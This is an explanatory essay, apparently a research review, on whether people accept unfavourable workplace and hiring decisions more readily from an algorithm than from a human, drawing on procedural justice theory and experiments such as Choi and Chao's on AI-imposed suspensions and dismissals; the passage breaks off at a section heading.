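# Does belief in a machine's impartiality make people accept harsher decisions?

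## What the question means and how it can be tested

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that a person then signs. Employers use it to screen applicants, lenders to judge borrowers, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and welfare agencies to look for fraud. A common guess is that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily from a machine than from a person, because a machine has no favourites and no temper. If so, an organisation could impose harsher decisions with less resistance by using an algorithm instead of a manager. Whether people react this way is a separate question from whether the software is biased, which is what most of the public argument is about.

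Suppose a manager reviews a warehouse worker's attendance and output and decides to dismiss them. In a second version of the case, the records, stated reasons and letter are the same, except that the letter names an algorithm. The two versions differ only in the decision agent, which is the person, system, or person advised by a system that is said to have made the decision.

For the guess to be true, the worker would have to see the algorithm as more impartial than the manager, and that belief would have to make the worker more willing to accept the dismissal. The increase in willingness would also have to be larger for a dismissal than for a milder penalty such as a week's suspension, because otherwise it would show only a general preference for machines. Perceived impartiality is the belief that the decision agent has no personal bias for or against anyone. People can hold this belief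 about a system that discriminates, so the guess could be true even if the algorithm isn't impartial.

### What makes a procedure seem fair

The relevant theory concerns procedural justice, which is how fair people consider the process behind a decision, as distinct from the decision itself. *Procedural Justice*, a 2015 handbook chapter by Bobocel and Gosse, traces the idea to the early 1970s, when the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran simulated legal disputes. Thibaut and Walker split a dispute into a phase in which the parties present evidence and a phase in which someone gives a verdict. The parties control both phases in mediation, only the presentation of evidence in an adversarial trial, and neither phase before an inquisitor.

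*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes a study in which Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and several ways of settling them, described without words like "lawyer" and "judge". A strong majority picked the adversarial procedure as the fairest. People wanted to put their case even when someone else would decide it. Thibaut and Walker explained this by self-interest, arguing that control over the evidence gives people indirect control over the result.

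Gerald Leventhal, another social psychologist, was thinking about how people share out rewards and not about courts. In 1980 he proposed six rules by which people might judge a procedure. He was largely speculating, as Bobocel and Gosse point out, but later studies have supported the list. Applied to the dismissed worker, the rules are:

- Consistency: the firm applies the same standard to every worker, and the same one this month as last.
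- Bias suppression: neither self-interest nor preconception steers the decision.
- Accuracy: the decision rests on good information (the attendance records are right).
- Correctability: someone can modify or reverse a wrong decision.
- Representativeness: the procedure reflects the concerns of the people it affects. Most researchers file "voice", the chance to have one's say, under this rule.
- Ethicality: the procedure fits the worker's own moral standards, which might rule out, for example, covert filming.

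Leventhal did not think people weigh the six equally. The weights shift with the setting.

In 1988 the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that self-interest could not account for all the findings. On their view, people also infer from a procedure where they stand in a group. They look for neutrality, for signs that the authority means well, and for polite and respectful treatment, which they take as recognition of their standing. MacCoun reports that ratings of dignity and respect are repeatedly among the strongest correlates of perceived fairness, though sceptics find it hard to believe that politeness could matter as much as money. In a study of people in injury lawsuits, perceived dignity explained more of their satisfaction with the outcome than the length of the case or what it had cost them.

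Procedural justice theory does not by itself predict that people will prefer to be dismissed by an algorithm rather than a manager. The prediction depends on whether they give most weight to neutrality, a hearing or standing. An algorithm may do well on neutrality, but it gives the worker no hearing unless the firm adds one. Its effect on standing could go either way. A program cannot show the worker contempt, but a firm that leaves a dismissal to a program may seem to think the worker is not worth a manager's time.

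### Why procedure matters most when the news is bad

Robert Folger and his colleagues coined the term "fair process effect" in 1979 for the greater satisfaction people feel when they have had a voice in a decision. Researchers now use it more broadly to mean that people take a bad outcome better when they think the procedure was fair. Tyler and his colleagues found the effect even among defendants with long prison sentences, who were more satisfied and thought better of the authorities when they saw the decision-makers as honest and unbiased.

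*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) examines when the effect is strong, using results from 45 independent samples that included laid-off workers, litigants, and students doing paid clerical tasks. Procedure usually made a large difference when the outcome was bad and a smaller one when it was good, a pattern called an interaction effect. Unfair procedure together with a bad outcome produced an especially hostile reaction. In one experiment, Jerald Greenberg gave students fair or unfair pay for clerical work and varied both how sound the basis for the payment was and how considerately the experimenter behaved. Students who received both unfair pay and unfair treatment stole the most.

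The most promising theory for the claim about machines is that people examine a procedure mainly when they lose. If so, their beliefs about who or what made the decision should also matter mainly when they lose. Choi and Chao (2024) use this reasoning in *For Me or Against Me?*, a set of six experiments on workplace decisions, arguing that people ask little about who decided unless they didn't get what they wanted.

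The pattern may not hold for severe penalties. Most of the 45 samples measure outcome favourability (whether a decision is good or bad for the person judging it) or how fair people thought the outcome was, rather than severity (how much harm an unfavourable decision does). Several do measure severity, and those on layoffs and pay fit the usual pattern. In a manufacturing plant with a year-long pay freeze, for example, management's explanation made more difference to the employees whom the freeze hurt most, on all five of the researchers' measures. Results for punishment are more mixed. Among 79 employees whose supervisors had disciplined them, only five of 18 possible interactions between the harshness of the punishment and the supervisor's conduct were significant. In a laboratory that had introduced drug testing, the perceived severity of the consequences interacted with advance notice,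 voice, considerate treatment and testing only for cause, but not with the accuracy of the test or the presence of a grievance procedure.

The other caution is that a fair procedure can make a bad outcome more damaging to self-esteem. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found no interaction between procedure and outcome in a few samples and a reversed interaction in a few others. The reversals tended to appear when researchers measured self-evaluation. After an exam, for instance, the outcome mattered more to students' self-esteem when they thought the marking was fair. This makes sense if a fair procedure keeps people from blaming the process for a bad result. A worker who believes that an impartial system selected them for dismissal may contest the decision less but feel worse about themselves.

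### The worry about fair-looking procedures

If fair procedure makes losses easier to bear, the appearance of fair procedure may do so too, and that appearance is easy to create. Ronald Cohen raised this concern in 1985 about schemes that give employees a limited say in company decisions. He argued that because employer and employee have conflicting interests, a limited say can serve as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". Craig Haney's essay "Let Them Eat Due Process" makes a related complaint about American law, arguing that a focus on procedure distracts from large and lasting inequalities.

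The best evidence for the worry is an experiment that Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990. Students did a work task, and the experimenter set their workload. One group had no say. A second group heard a demanding provisional schedule, gave their opinions, and then got a lighter one. The experimenter told a third group that the schedule was final but that he welcomed their comments, then listened and repeated the same schedule. The students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke after it still rated the procedure fairer than the students with no say did, and felt they had more control, even though their comments could not change the schedule.

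MacCoun adds a story from a settlement conference. The lawyers had agreed on terms, but one plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and let her tell her story, and she then agreed to the settlement. One can read that as kindness or as manipulation. MacCoun thinks procedural fairness helps people who disagree to live with collective decisions, but also leaves them open to exploitation by whoever controls the procedure.

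A fair procedure can only do so much to make a bad result acceptable. Linda Skitka found that people who had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence judged a conviction unfair no matter how fair the trial had been. Critics also object to the suggestion, in older versions of the argument, that scholars can see through a system that ordinary people misunderstand. MacCoun's answer is to test whether people's beliefs about what a procedure does match what it actually does.

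The worry is slightly different for algorithms. The cue is neutrality instead of voice, and the organisation need not stage anything, because many people may already believe that machines are impartial. A test should look for a mismatch between how impartial people think a system is and how it actually treats them.

### Impartial, accurate, consistent, correctable

Calling a machine "objective" fails to distinguish between several of Leventhal's rules. Suppose the warehouse algorithm counts hospital appointments as unexplained absences. It is impartial in the sense that personal dislike plays no part in its decisions, and it is consistent because it treats every worker with hospital appointments alike. But it is also wrong, and its consistency makes things worse by repeating the error for every worker in that position. If no one at the firm can reopen the case, the decision is uncorrectable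 as well. Even without personal dislike, the algorithm may disadvantage disabled workers as a group.

People sometimes judge these qualities separately. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of 39 studies, describes interviews in which some respondents thought algorithms were impartial by definition and could differ only in accuracy. Other respondents thought it unfair for a system to make an important decision from past data at all. In another of the studies, German and American participants rated algorithms higher for consistency and people higher for personableness. An overall fairness score would have hidden both results.

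These beliefs also don't have to match how the system actually works. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people judge a system, often by rules of thumb, against their own picture of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. If so, a system can satisfy a mathematical definition of fairness and still seem unjust to people. The reverse should also be possible. The framework is at an early stage and has not been tested against data, but it explains why experimenters have to ask participants what they believe about an algorithm instead of assuming it.

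Evidence that impartiality in particular matters comes from research on human authorities. In two experiments, *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2005) found that people who had no chance to speak reacted worst when they also had grounds to suspect bias, for example because the experimenter had voiced attitudes in favour of another participant. In the second experiment, bias made a difference only to those without a voice. Algorithmic decisions usually deny people a voice, and people without a voice are the ones who react most strongly to suspected bias. If they don't suspect the machine of bias, they may react less badly to having no say than they would if a manager had decided. This is an extrapolation, since neither experiment involved machines.

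### Going along with a decision and checking it

Acceptance is willingness to go along with a decision. Researchers measure it by ratings, by stated intentions, such as whether someone would appeal, or by behaviour. Scrutiny is effort spent checking or contesting a decision, such as an appeal, an audit, an override or a demand for reasons. The two are separate. A dismissed worker may think the decision outrageous and not appeal, because appeals cost money and seem hopeless. Another may think it probably right and still ask to see the records. Choi and Chao define acceptance as accepting an outcome without challenging it, which suits their purpose but does not separate acceptance from a lack of scrutiny.

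The result depends on how acceptance is measured. In a survey of Californians' dealings with police and courts, Tyler and Yuen Huo found that trust in the authority and fair treatment predicted acceptance fairly well, with standardised coefficients of .46 and .32 (zero would mean no association). The coefficients were .12 and .06 for a direct measure of compliance. Perceived fairness seems to affect what people say about a decision more than whether they comply with it, at least where the authority can use force.

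The link is stronger where people have a real choice about contesting. In court-run arbitration that either side could reject in favour of a trial, perceived fairness of the procedure predicted acceptance of the award better than the size of the award did (.47 against .20). Lind and colleagues interviewed 996 workers who had been fired or laid off. Whether the workers filed a claim correlated most strongly with how they felt the firm had treated them at the termination, more than with how much money they expected to win. These are correlations, but follow-up interviews four months later suggested that the feeling came before the claim. This study is probably the nearest precedent for the warehouse case, but it concerns honest and respectful treatment, not impartiality.

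It also matters whose reaction a study records. The person affected has lost something and can appeal. Onlookers are not directly harmed, but they vote, complain, quit and sit on juries. Employees who keep their jobs after a layoff are onlookers in this sense, and Brockner's studies show that they too respond to how the firm handled the layoff. The official who signs off the decision can check or override it, and may find it easier to sign a severe one if an algorithm recommended it. Procedural justice research has little to offer on officials because, as MacCoun notes, it now mostly studies people on the receiving end of procedures, not those who carry them out.

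Many of the studies on algorithms are vignette experiments, in which people react to a written scenario whose details the researchers vary at random. A participant who imagines being dismissed is somewhere between an onlooker and a person affected. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that before an outcome, people favour whichever procedure seems likely to give them the best result, while afterwards they judge it by how well the authority treated them. Reactions to an imagined dismissal may therefore be a poor guide to reactions to a real one.

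### The test

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people see algorithms as fairer than human decision-makers. The review by Starke and colleagues, the usual starting point, found fourteen experiments that made this comparison. In some, people saw the algorithm as fairer. In several others, notably on hiring and criminal justice, they saw the human as fairer, and the rest found no difference. An average over all decisions would therefore be uninformative, and outcome and severity need to be examined separately.

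A suitable experiment has four versions of the warehouse story: a manager or an algorithm imposes a suspension or a dismissal. Participants read one version each and rate their acceptance. The researcher then fits this equation:

acceptance = b0 + b1(AI) + b2(severity) + b3(AI × severity)

AI is 1 when the algorithm decides and 0 when the manager does. Severity is 1 for dismissal and 0 for suspension. So b0 is the average acceptance of a suspension imposed by the manager, and b1 is how much acceptance changes if the algorithm imposes the suspension instead. b2 is the change in acceptance from suspension to dismissal when the manager decides, and it should be negative. b3 is that same change when the algorithm decides, minus b2. It is positive if the harsher penalty reduces acceptance less under the algorithm than under the manager, and negative if it reduces acceptance more.

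The claim holds only if b3 is positive. A positive b1 without a positive b3 means that people go along with the algorithm more readily whether its decisions are harsh or lenient. The figures below are invented and use a scale from 1 (would not go along at all) to 7 (would go along fully).

| Invented pattern | Manager suspends | Manager dismisses | Algorithm suspends | Algorithm dismisses | b1 | b3 |
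|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preference for the algorithm | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Algorithm softens the harsher penalty | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Dislike of the algorithm shrinks | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |

Under the manager, acceptance falls by 2.0 points in every row. In the row where the algorithm softens the harsher penalty, acceptance under the algorithm falls by only 1.0, so b3 = +1.0. The shrinking-dislike row has the same b3, but people there still accept a dismissal less readily from the algorithm than from the manager (2.5 against 3.0). A positive b3 is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because b1 + b3, the algorithm's advantage at the harsher penalty, must also be positive.

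Rating scales can also produce this pattern by accident. If people dislike a suspension more when an algorithm imposes it, and everyone rates every dismissal near 1, acceptance has less room to fall under the algorithm, so b3 is positive without any psychological cause. Many experiments compare a favourable decision with an unfavourable one and never vary severity. The same equation works for them, with "unfavourable" in place of "severity". A positive b3 then shows that an unfavourable decision lowers acceptance less when a machine makes it, which is weaker than showing that this effect grows as decisions get harsher.

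Even a clear result would not show why people accept an algorithm's dismissal more readily. They might think the algorithm is more accurate, or that arguing with a computer is pointless. They might also find it hard to imagine a different result from a system that follows fixed rules, a possibility that Choi and Chao raise themselves. To attribute the effect to perceived impartiality, researchers have to measure it, show that it differs between manager and algorithm, and show that the algorithm's advantage shrinks when they control for it. This evidence is still partly correlational, because the researchers did not assign the belief at random. A better design changes the belief directly, for instance by telling half the participants that the algorithm learned from the past decisions of a prejudiced manager. If the algorithm's advantage at dismissal then disappears in that group, while participants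 still think it just as accurate and just as hard to argue with, impartiality is the likely cause.

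## Workplace penalties: suspension and dismissal by an AI system

Choi and Chao's six experiments on workplace decisions, with 2,794 participants in total, provide the most direct support for the claim. Two of them resemble the warehouse test because they compare a suspension with a dismissal. Participants imagined a decision by an AI system or a person, except in Study 4, where they actually received one. When the decision went against them, they tended to rate the AI as fairer than the person.

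| Study | Participants | Recruited | Analysed | Unfavourable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students in Asia | 243 | 177 | No credit for a project, no offer to return |
| 2 | US adults online | 454 | 421 | No bonus |
| 3A | US adults online | 301 | 248 | Three months' suspension, or dismissal |
| 3B | Adults online outside the US, mostly in Europe and Africa | 699 | 638 | Three months' suspension, or dismissal |
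| 4 | Students in Asia | 242 | 218 | Five extra rounds of a clicking task |
| 5 | Adults online, worldwide | 1,208 | 1,092 | No bonus |

Choi and Chao registered the design and analysis of Studies 3B and 5 in advance, but not those of the other four.

### Losing a dispute

In Study 1, students imagined being interns in a dispute with another intern over who deserved the credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. One group read that the case would go to an HR manager with "10 years of experience in handling personnel issues", and the other that it would go to an HR artificial intelligence system trained on ten years of personnel data. In both versions, the decision-maker reviewed similar past incidents, the interns' earlier behaviour and company policy. Each student then learned whether they had won or lost, and rated on seven-point scales how fair, impartial and free of bias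 the decision-maker was. Choi and Chao combined the three ratings into one fairness score, which therefore largely measures perceived impartiality.

The table below sets the manager's score among students who won at zero and gives the other scores relative to it.

| | Student wins | Student loses | Effect of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0 | −1.84 | −1.84 |
| AI | −0.23 | −1.12 | −0.89 |
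| AI minus manager | −0.23 | +0.72 | +0.95 |

Losing lowered the manager's score by 1.84 points and the AI's by only 0.89, an interaction effect of 0.95. The AI scored 0.72 points higher than the manager among losers, which is statistically significant, and 0.23 lower among winners, which is not. Still, about a quarter of the interaction comes from the winners' slightly lower ratings of the AI, which have nothing to do with tolerating bad news. The difference among winners may be real, since Choi and Chao (2021) reported in an earlier conference abstract, *Fairness Vs. Sociability*, that people reacted worse to an AI's favourable decisions because it seemed less sociable.

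Study 2 tested working adults in a dispute over a bonus. The AI's score was 0.31 below the manager's when participants got the bonus (again not significant) and 0.53 above it when they didn't, an interaction of 0.84. Participants also rated how acceptable the decision was, from 1 to 7. Choi and Chao estimated how much whether an AI or a manager decided affected acceptance through perceived fairness. This indirect effect was 0.61 points higher when participants didn't get the bonus than when they did.

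An indirect effect measures only the part of the difference in acceptance that comes through perceived fairness. Someone might think the AI fairer than a manager but still find its decision harder to accept because no person had looked at the case. The second reaction would partly offset the first, but the indirect effect would not include it. So the result is good evidence that people who see an AI as fairer accept its decision more readily, but weaker evidence that people accept its decisions more readily overall.

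Losing the bonus lowered perceived fairness by 2.35 points when a manager decided and by 1.51 points when the AI did, so most of the drop remained. If a company switched to an AI because of these results, employees who lost a bonus would still think the decision much less fair than those who received one.

### Suspension against dismissal

Only Studies 3A and 3B vary severity. Participants imagined working for a transport company and causing a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. An HR manager with ten years of experience or an AI system with ten years of data, as before, then let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them immediately. Participants rated the decision's fairness, their acceptance of it and their commitment to the company. In both studies, participants saw dismissal as fairer when it came from the AI, which increased their acceptance of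 it. The AI had no significant advantage when it suspended them or let them off.

Choi and Chao coded the three conditions as −1, 0 and 1, so each of their two published figures shows how far the AI's advantage in one condition departs from its average over all three, although they describe the figures as comparing no penalty with suspension and no penalty with dismissal. The three departures add up to zero, so the third can be calculated from the other two. All are in points of acceptance and include only the part of the AI's advantage that runs through fairness.

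| Departure from the AI's average advantage | No penalty | Suspension | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3A | −0.31 | −0.17 | +0.48 |
| Study 3B | +0.01 | −0.30 | +0.29 |

The claim holds only if the AI's advantage grows between suspension and dismissal. It grew by 0.65 points in 3A and 0.59 in 3B. The main analyses don't test this increase directly, but two quite different samples gave nearly the same estimate, which is encouraging.

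The results are less consistent for the step from no penalty to suspension. The AI's advantage rises by 0.14 in 3A but falls by 0.31 in 3B, the larger study. Choi and Chao had not expected this fall and decline to interpret it because the AI's effect in the suspension condition was not significant by itself. That is a reason not to claim that people resent an AI's suspensions, but the fall still matters to the shape of the relationship. If tolerance for the AI grew steadily with severity, its advantage should rise at both steps, and in 3B it doesn't.

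A threshold fits the two studies better, with no advantage until the employee loses the job. That threshold may depend on something other than severity. Dismissal ends the relationship with the employer and suspension does not, so the two differ in kind as well as in severity. A driver who has crashed while speeding may also see three months' suspension as lenient, in which case only the dismissal was really bad news. With one offence and three penalties, the data can't separate these explanations. An experiment ranging from a written warning through suspensions of different lengths to dismissal would be much more informative.

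People may also stop seeing an AI's decisions as fair when they become too harsh. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 players in a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft made three attempts to craft an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid 0, 20 or 50 cents. Human managers paid 29 cents a round on average. An AI manager that followed rules about the pace of progress paid 18 cents, roughly 40% less, and players thought it about as fair as the humans. A second AI, trained on crowdworkers' assessments of gameplay videos, paid 11 cents. Players rated it less fair than the human managers, and their motivation fell.

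People appeared to tolerate a pay cut from a machine until it got too deep, the reverse of what the claim predicts. But Dong and colleagues point out that the two AI managers also judged the work differently, so the depth of the cut may not be the reason. The 40% figure also needs careful interpretation. The rule-based AI gave the top rating only 1% of the time, against 46% for human managers. It gave the middle rating 88% of the time, and 61% of players had put themselves in the middle category. Dong and colleagues found no good evidence that it rated players below their own estimates more often than human managers did. Players also couldn't talk to each other, so they had no way of learning that a human would have paid more. Many may have tolerated the pay cut because they didn't know about it.

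### No temper, or no favourites?

In Study 4, Choi and Chao used a small but real setback instead of a story. Students clicked on dots as they appeared on screen, and believed that either an AI or a research assistant was assessing their practice round. Every student, whatever their score, then heard that they had to do five more rounds before the final one. Students rated the AI as fairer than the assistant, and those who gave higher fairness ratings scored better in the final round, after adjusting for initial scores.

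This is the only behavioural measure in the six experiments, and it is weak evidence of acceptance. A student who clicks fast may be trying hard without agreeing with the assessment. Choi and Chao excluded 24 students for not following instructions, including for not completing the task, so the results would leave out any student who protested by giving up. Students also rated the assessor after the final round, so some may have thought better of the assessor because they felt that the round had gone well.

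The study is more useful for explaining why the AI seemed fairer. Students rated how objective and how unemotional the assessor was, which roughly matches the popular belief that a machine has no favourites and no temper. Both ratings helped to explain the difference in perceived fairness, but only unemotionality formed a significant indirect path from the decision agent through fairness to the final score. This suggests that part of the appeal of getting bad news from a machine is that nobody can have given it in anger. It does not prove that unemotionality matters more than objectivity, because Choi and Chao did not test one path against the other.

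A decision made without anger can still be wrong, as the warehouse algorithm's treatment of hospital appointments was. Lack of emotion could also be a drawback when a decision requires a conversation. In Choi and Chao's scenarios, nobody asks the employee for their side of the story, so a human manager has no chance to listen well. Choi and Chao expect lack of emotion to be less of an advantage in mediation, where the mediator has to understand how people feel.

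### What a warning about bias did

Study 5 comes close to the experiment in which half the participants learn that the algorithm picked up a manager's prejudices. Everyone lost the bonus. One group read about an HR manager, another about an AI system, and a third about the same AI system with an added paragraph explaining that such systems learn from managers' past decisions and can reproduce their biases. Choi and Chao also changed the description so that the manager and the AI both worked from the company's policy manuals. This was sensible because, in the earlier studies, an AI trained on ten years of data might have seemed better informed than a manager relying on ten years of memory.

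They report that participants rated the AI as fairer than the manager, and that the warning removed the difference. The first finding holds up, but the second depends on the same kind of coding as in Studies 3A and 3B. Relative to the average of all three groups, the AI scored +0.14 and the AI with a warning +0.01, so the manager must have scored about −0.15. The AI therefore scored about 0.29 higher than the manager. The AI with a warning was roughly halfway between them, 0.13 below the AI without a warning and 0.16 above the manager. If the three groups were about equal in size, the last two differences each have a standard error of around 0.10 and neither is distinguishable from zero, so the warning may have removed the AI's lead, halved it or had no effect.

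Choi and Chao partly acknowledge this when they write that people may place a biased AI between an ordinary AI and a human. Even a clear drop would leave some doubt about its cause, because a system that reproduces managers' biases also sounds less accurate.

The lead of 0.29 is smaller than the 0.53 in Study 2, which used nearly the same story. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but part of the lead in Study 2 may have come from the AI's apparent command of the data.

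### Would anyone appeal?

In a 2026 article for managers in HKUST Business Review, Chao and Choi write that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" a negative decision if an AI made it. None of the six experiments measured this, because participants could not appeal or ask for reasons and were not asked whether they would. Instead, they rated fairness, said how acceptable the decision was, answered three questions about their commitment to the company or clicked on dots.

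The prediction is plausible, given how closely claims followed perceived treatment among the dismissed workers Lind and his colleagues interviewed. But some former drivers have sued transport companies, claiming that an algorithm dismissed them unfairly. Chao and Choi advise firms to offer explanations, appeal channels and human review, and to track complaints and appeals. A firm that followed this advice would have the data to test their prediction, especially if it compared similar penalties from managers and from the software.

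In Study 1, Choi and Chao excluded 66 of 243 students, more than a quarter, for not following instructions or for failing to recall who had decided or what the decision was. In the other studies they excluded 7% to 18% of participants. Because they did this after random assignment, the groups they compared may no longer have been quite alike. The results also describe people who noticed who had made the decision. Employees who skim a dismissal letter may not register that an algorithm decided. If they don't, its role can hardly soften their reaction, so the effect across a whole workforce would probably be smaller.

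### When people judge the machine more harshly

Choi and Chao say the AI has an advantage because people see it as impartial. Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, offer a different reason people might judge a machine less harshly. According to attribution theory, people blame someone less for a result outside their control, and an AI may seem to have less control than a human expert because others programmed it and chose to use it.

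In one study, 541 American adults read one of two scenarios. In one, a patient died after brain surgery by a veteran surgeon or an "AI Robot Doctor". In the other, the participant lost a lawsuit over stolen life savings before a human jury or an "AI Robot jury". Participants thought the AI had less control than the humans, which raised its fairness rating by 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They also thought it had performed less consistently, which lowered the rating by 0.10 points. Overall, the AI scored 0.44 points below the humans, so these two perceptions leave most of the gap (about 0.37 points) unexplained.

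A 0.03-point difference from excusing the software is far too small to explain Choi and Chao's results, even allowing for the different scales. The consequences would also differ, because a worker who excuses the software on the grounds that the firm chose to use it may still sue the firm.

The overall result is the more serious problem for the claim, because these outcomes were severe and people judged the machine more harshly. The scenarios may explain some of this. A failed operation raises doubts about skill more than about bias, and the surgeon had a Harvard degree while the AI had no credentials. Jones-Jang and Park's second experiment suggests that expectations may also matter. They told 599 participants that experts had put their chances of winning a lawsuit or getting a job at either 97% or 50%, and then that they had failed. Participants rated the AI and the human about equally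 fair when the chance had been 50%, but rated the AI much less fair than the human when it had been 97%.

This could help reconcile the two sets of findings. Choi and Chao's driver had been speeding and caused an accident, so a penalty can't have been a surprise. A warehouse worker with a spotless record who receives a dismissal letter is closer to the person with a 97% chance, and may be less forgiving of the algorithm. Surprise is unlikely to explain everything, because the outcome of Choi and Chao's disputes over credit was uncertain and the AI still fared better than the manager. No experiment seems to have varied both how severe a penalty was and how expected it was.

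School pupils have also accepted a grade less readily from an AI than from a teacher. Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026), in *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 250 seventh-grade pupils in the Chinese province of Henan to imagine that their regular teacher or an AI grading system had given their maths homework 6 out of 10. Average acceptance on a seven-point scale was 4.48 for the teacher and 3.47 for the AI. A short explanation of the lost marks raised the teacher's fairness rating by 0.82 points on a five-point scale and the AI's by only 0.25, so explaining the decision widened the gap in perceived fairness.

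These results are less reliable than the sample size suggests because Zhang and colleagues assigned one whole class to each version. A class that happened to like its maths teacher would produce the same result as a real preference for human marking. They describe the four classes as similar in composition and earlier attitudes, which helps, but four classes are not many. They also gave every pupil the same disappointing mark, so the study can't show whether a bad mark widens or narrows the gap between teacher and AI.

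Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and Choi and Chao's to pupils' attachment to their teachers and limited experience of algorithmic marking. Attachment seems especially relevant to work. Participants in Choi and Chao's study know only that the HR manager has ten years' experience. Many employees know the manager who disciplines them, and one who trusts that manager might react more like the pupils. An employee with a grudge against the manager might be even more willing to accept discipline from a machine.

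### Real work and real money

Few studies impose a penalty with real consequences. Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, describes a laboratory experiment by Corgnet in which a human boss or an algorithm dismissed one of two workers. Workers tended to react worse when the human dismissed them, as Choi and Chao would predict. But the algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker, whereas the boss could choose freely, for instance by keeping a disabled worker who had tried hard. The workers may therefore have been responding to the certainty of a fixed rule rather than the absence of bias. Those who kept their jobs generally performed better if a human had chosen to keep them, although the difference was not significant for most tasks.

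Strobel's own experiment concerned bonuses. In the automated version, a manager set the performance threshold before seeing the work; in the other, the manager decided afterwards. Workers rated the two processes as about equally fair but chose to perform less well under the automated one.

Evidence from actual jobs is mixed too. In a field experiment reported in *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023), employees thought an AI's performance evaluations were fairer than the average manager's. They also thought the AI's evaluations were more accurate, so impartiality may not be the reason. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which workers under AI and human managers did not differ significantly in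 performance, motivation or perceived fairness. In a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The review also covers five preregistered studies in which people felt they had lower status when an algorithm managed them. These findings bear on standing, which Choi and Chao's fairness score leaves out.

Choi and Chao suggest that their finding may not extend to applicants. Earlier research found that applicants preferred a human decision-maker when they were accepted, but had no such preference when they were rejected. Choi and Chao think this is because applicants hope to gain something new, while employees in a dispute stand to lose something they already have. In their view, whether an AI or a human decides matters to applicants mainly when the news is good, and to employees mainly when it is bad. They have not tested this explanation. If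 it is right, an AI would soften the reaction to a dismissal but not to a rejected job application.

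## Hiring: rejection and discrimination by an algorithm

Many job applications are now rejected before a person has read them. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt cite surveys in which the share of US organisations using AI for personnel work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, with hiring the most common use. Another survey covered American, British and German executives. Where their firms had recruitment software, more than nine in ten used it to rank or screen out applicants. 88% agreed that qualified people miss out because their CVs don't match the job description exactly.

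A rejected applicant usually knows less about the reasons for the decision than a dismissed worker does. The rejection letter often gives no reasons, and the applicant never sees the applications that did better. If the software marks women down, auditors or journalists are more likely to discover it than any one applicant, and the public hears about it from them. We therefore need separate evidence on how applicants react to being rejected and how onlookers react to a pattern of discrimination.

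### A rejection from a person or from an algorithm

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how people react when a company accepts or rejects their application, for instance for a loan or a membership. Participants learned that either an algorithm or an employee had made the decision, then said what they thought of the company. Accepted applicants thought less well of the company when an algorithm had made the decision. The difference was smaller among rejected applicants. *How do customers feel about algorithms*, a Knowledge at Wharton article based on an interview with Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, describes rejected customers as equally unhappy whether an algorithm or an employee had decided.

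In the equation for the warehouse test, these results correspond to a negative b1 and a positive b3 that roughly cancel out. People lose their preference for a human when the news is bad, but they don't come to prefer the algorithm, whereas Choi and Chao's participants did. A company that used software to reject applicants would neither gain nor lose goodwill. The managers whom Yalcin and colleagues asked to predict the results had expected it to lose some.

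The explanation applies attribution theory to how people account for their own successes and failures. People like to take credit for an acceptance, which is easier when a person has seen something special in them than when an algorithm has processed them like everyone else. After a rejection, they protect their self-esteem by blaming the decision-maker, and they find an algorithm as easy to blame as a person. Puntoni adds that they use different strategies for each. Presumably they tell themselves that an employee was prejudiced or in a bad mood, or that an algorithm couldn't understand an unusual application. If so, people who believe a machine is impartial can't accuse it of prejudice, but they can still say it misunderstood their application.

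People's reactions to good news also fit the claim poorly. They don't seem to find an algorithm's approval more flattering than a person's, even though, as Puntoni points out, they expect algorithms to be more objective. In one study, every participant got into a country club, and the decision came from a robot, a person called Sam, or an algorithm also called Sam that had a cartoon face. Participants liked the club least when the robot had accepted them and about equally well in the other two cases, although a name and a cartoon face don't make an algorithm more objective.

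The Rotterdam School of Management (2022) reports two further results. Customers did not like an algorithm's acceptances any better when told that a person was monitoring it. When the company did not say who had decided, customers assumed that a human had. An applicant whose rejection does not say who decided will therefore probably blame a person, even if no person was involved. Beliefs about machines can affect the applicant's reaction only if the employer reveals that it used one.

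Rejection by a country club matters less than rejection for a job, and people who think badly of a company may not contest its decision. Research on hiring itself is less favourable to algorithms. *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, by Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, reports four studies in which people who took the applicant's role thought hiring by an algorithm less fair than hiring by a person, whether or not an algorithm helped that person.

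### Reduced to a number

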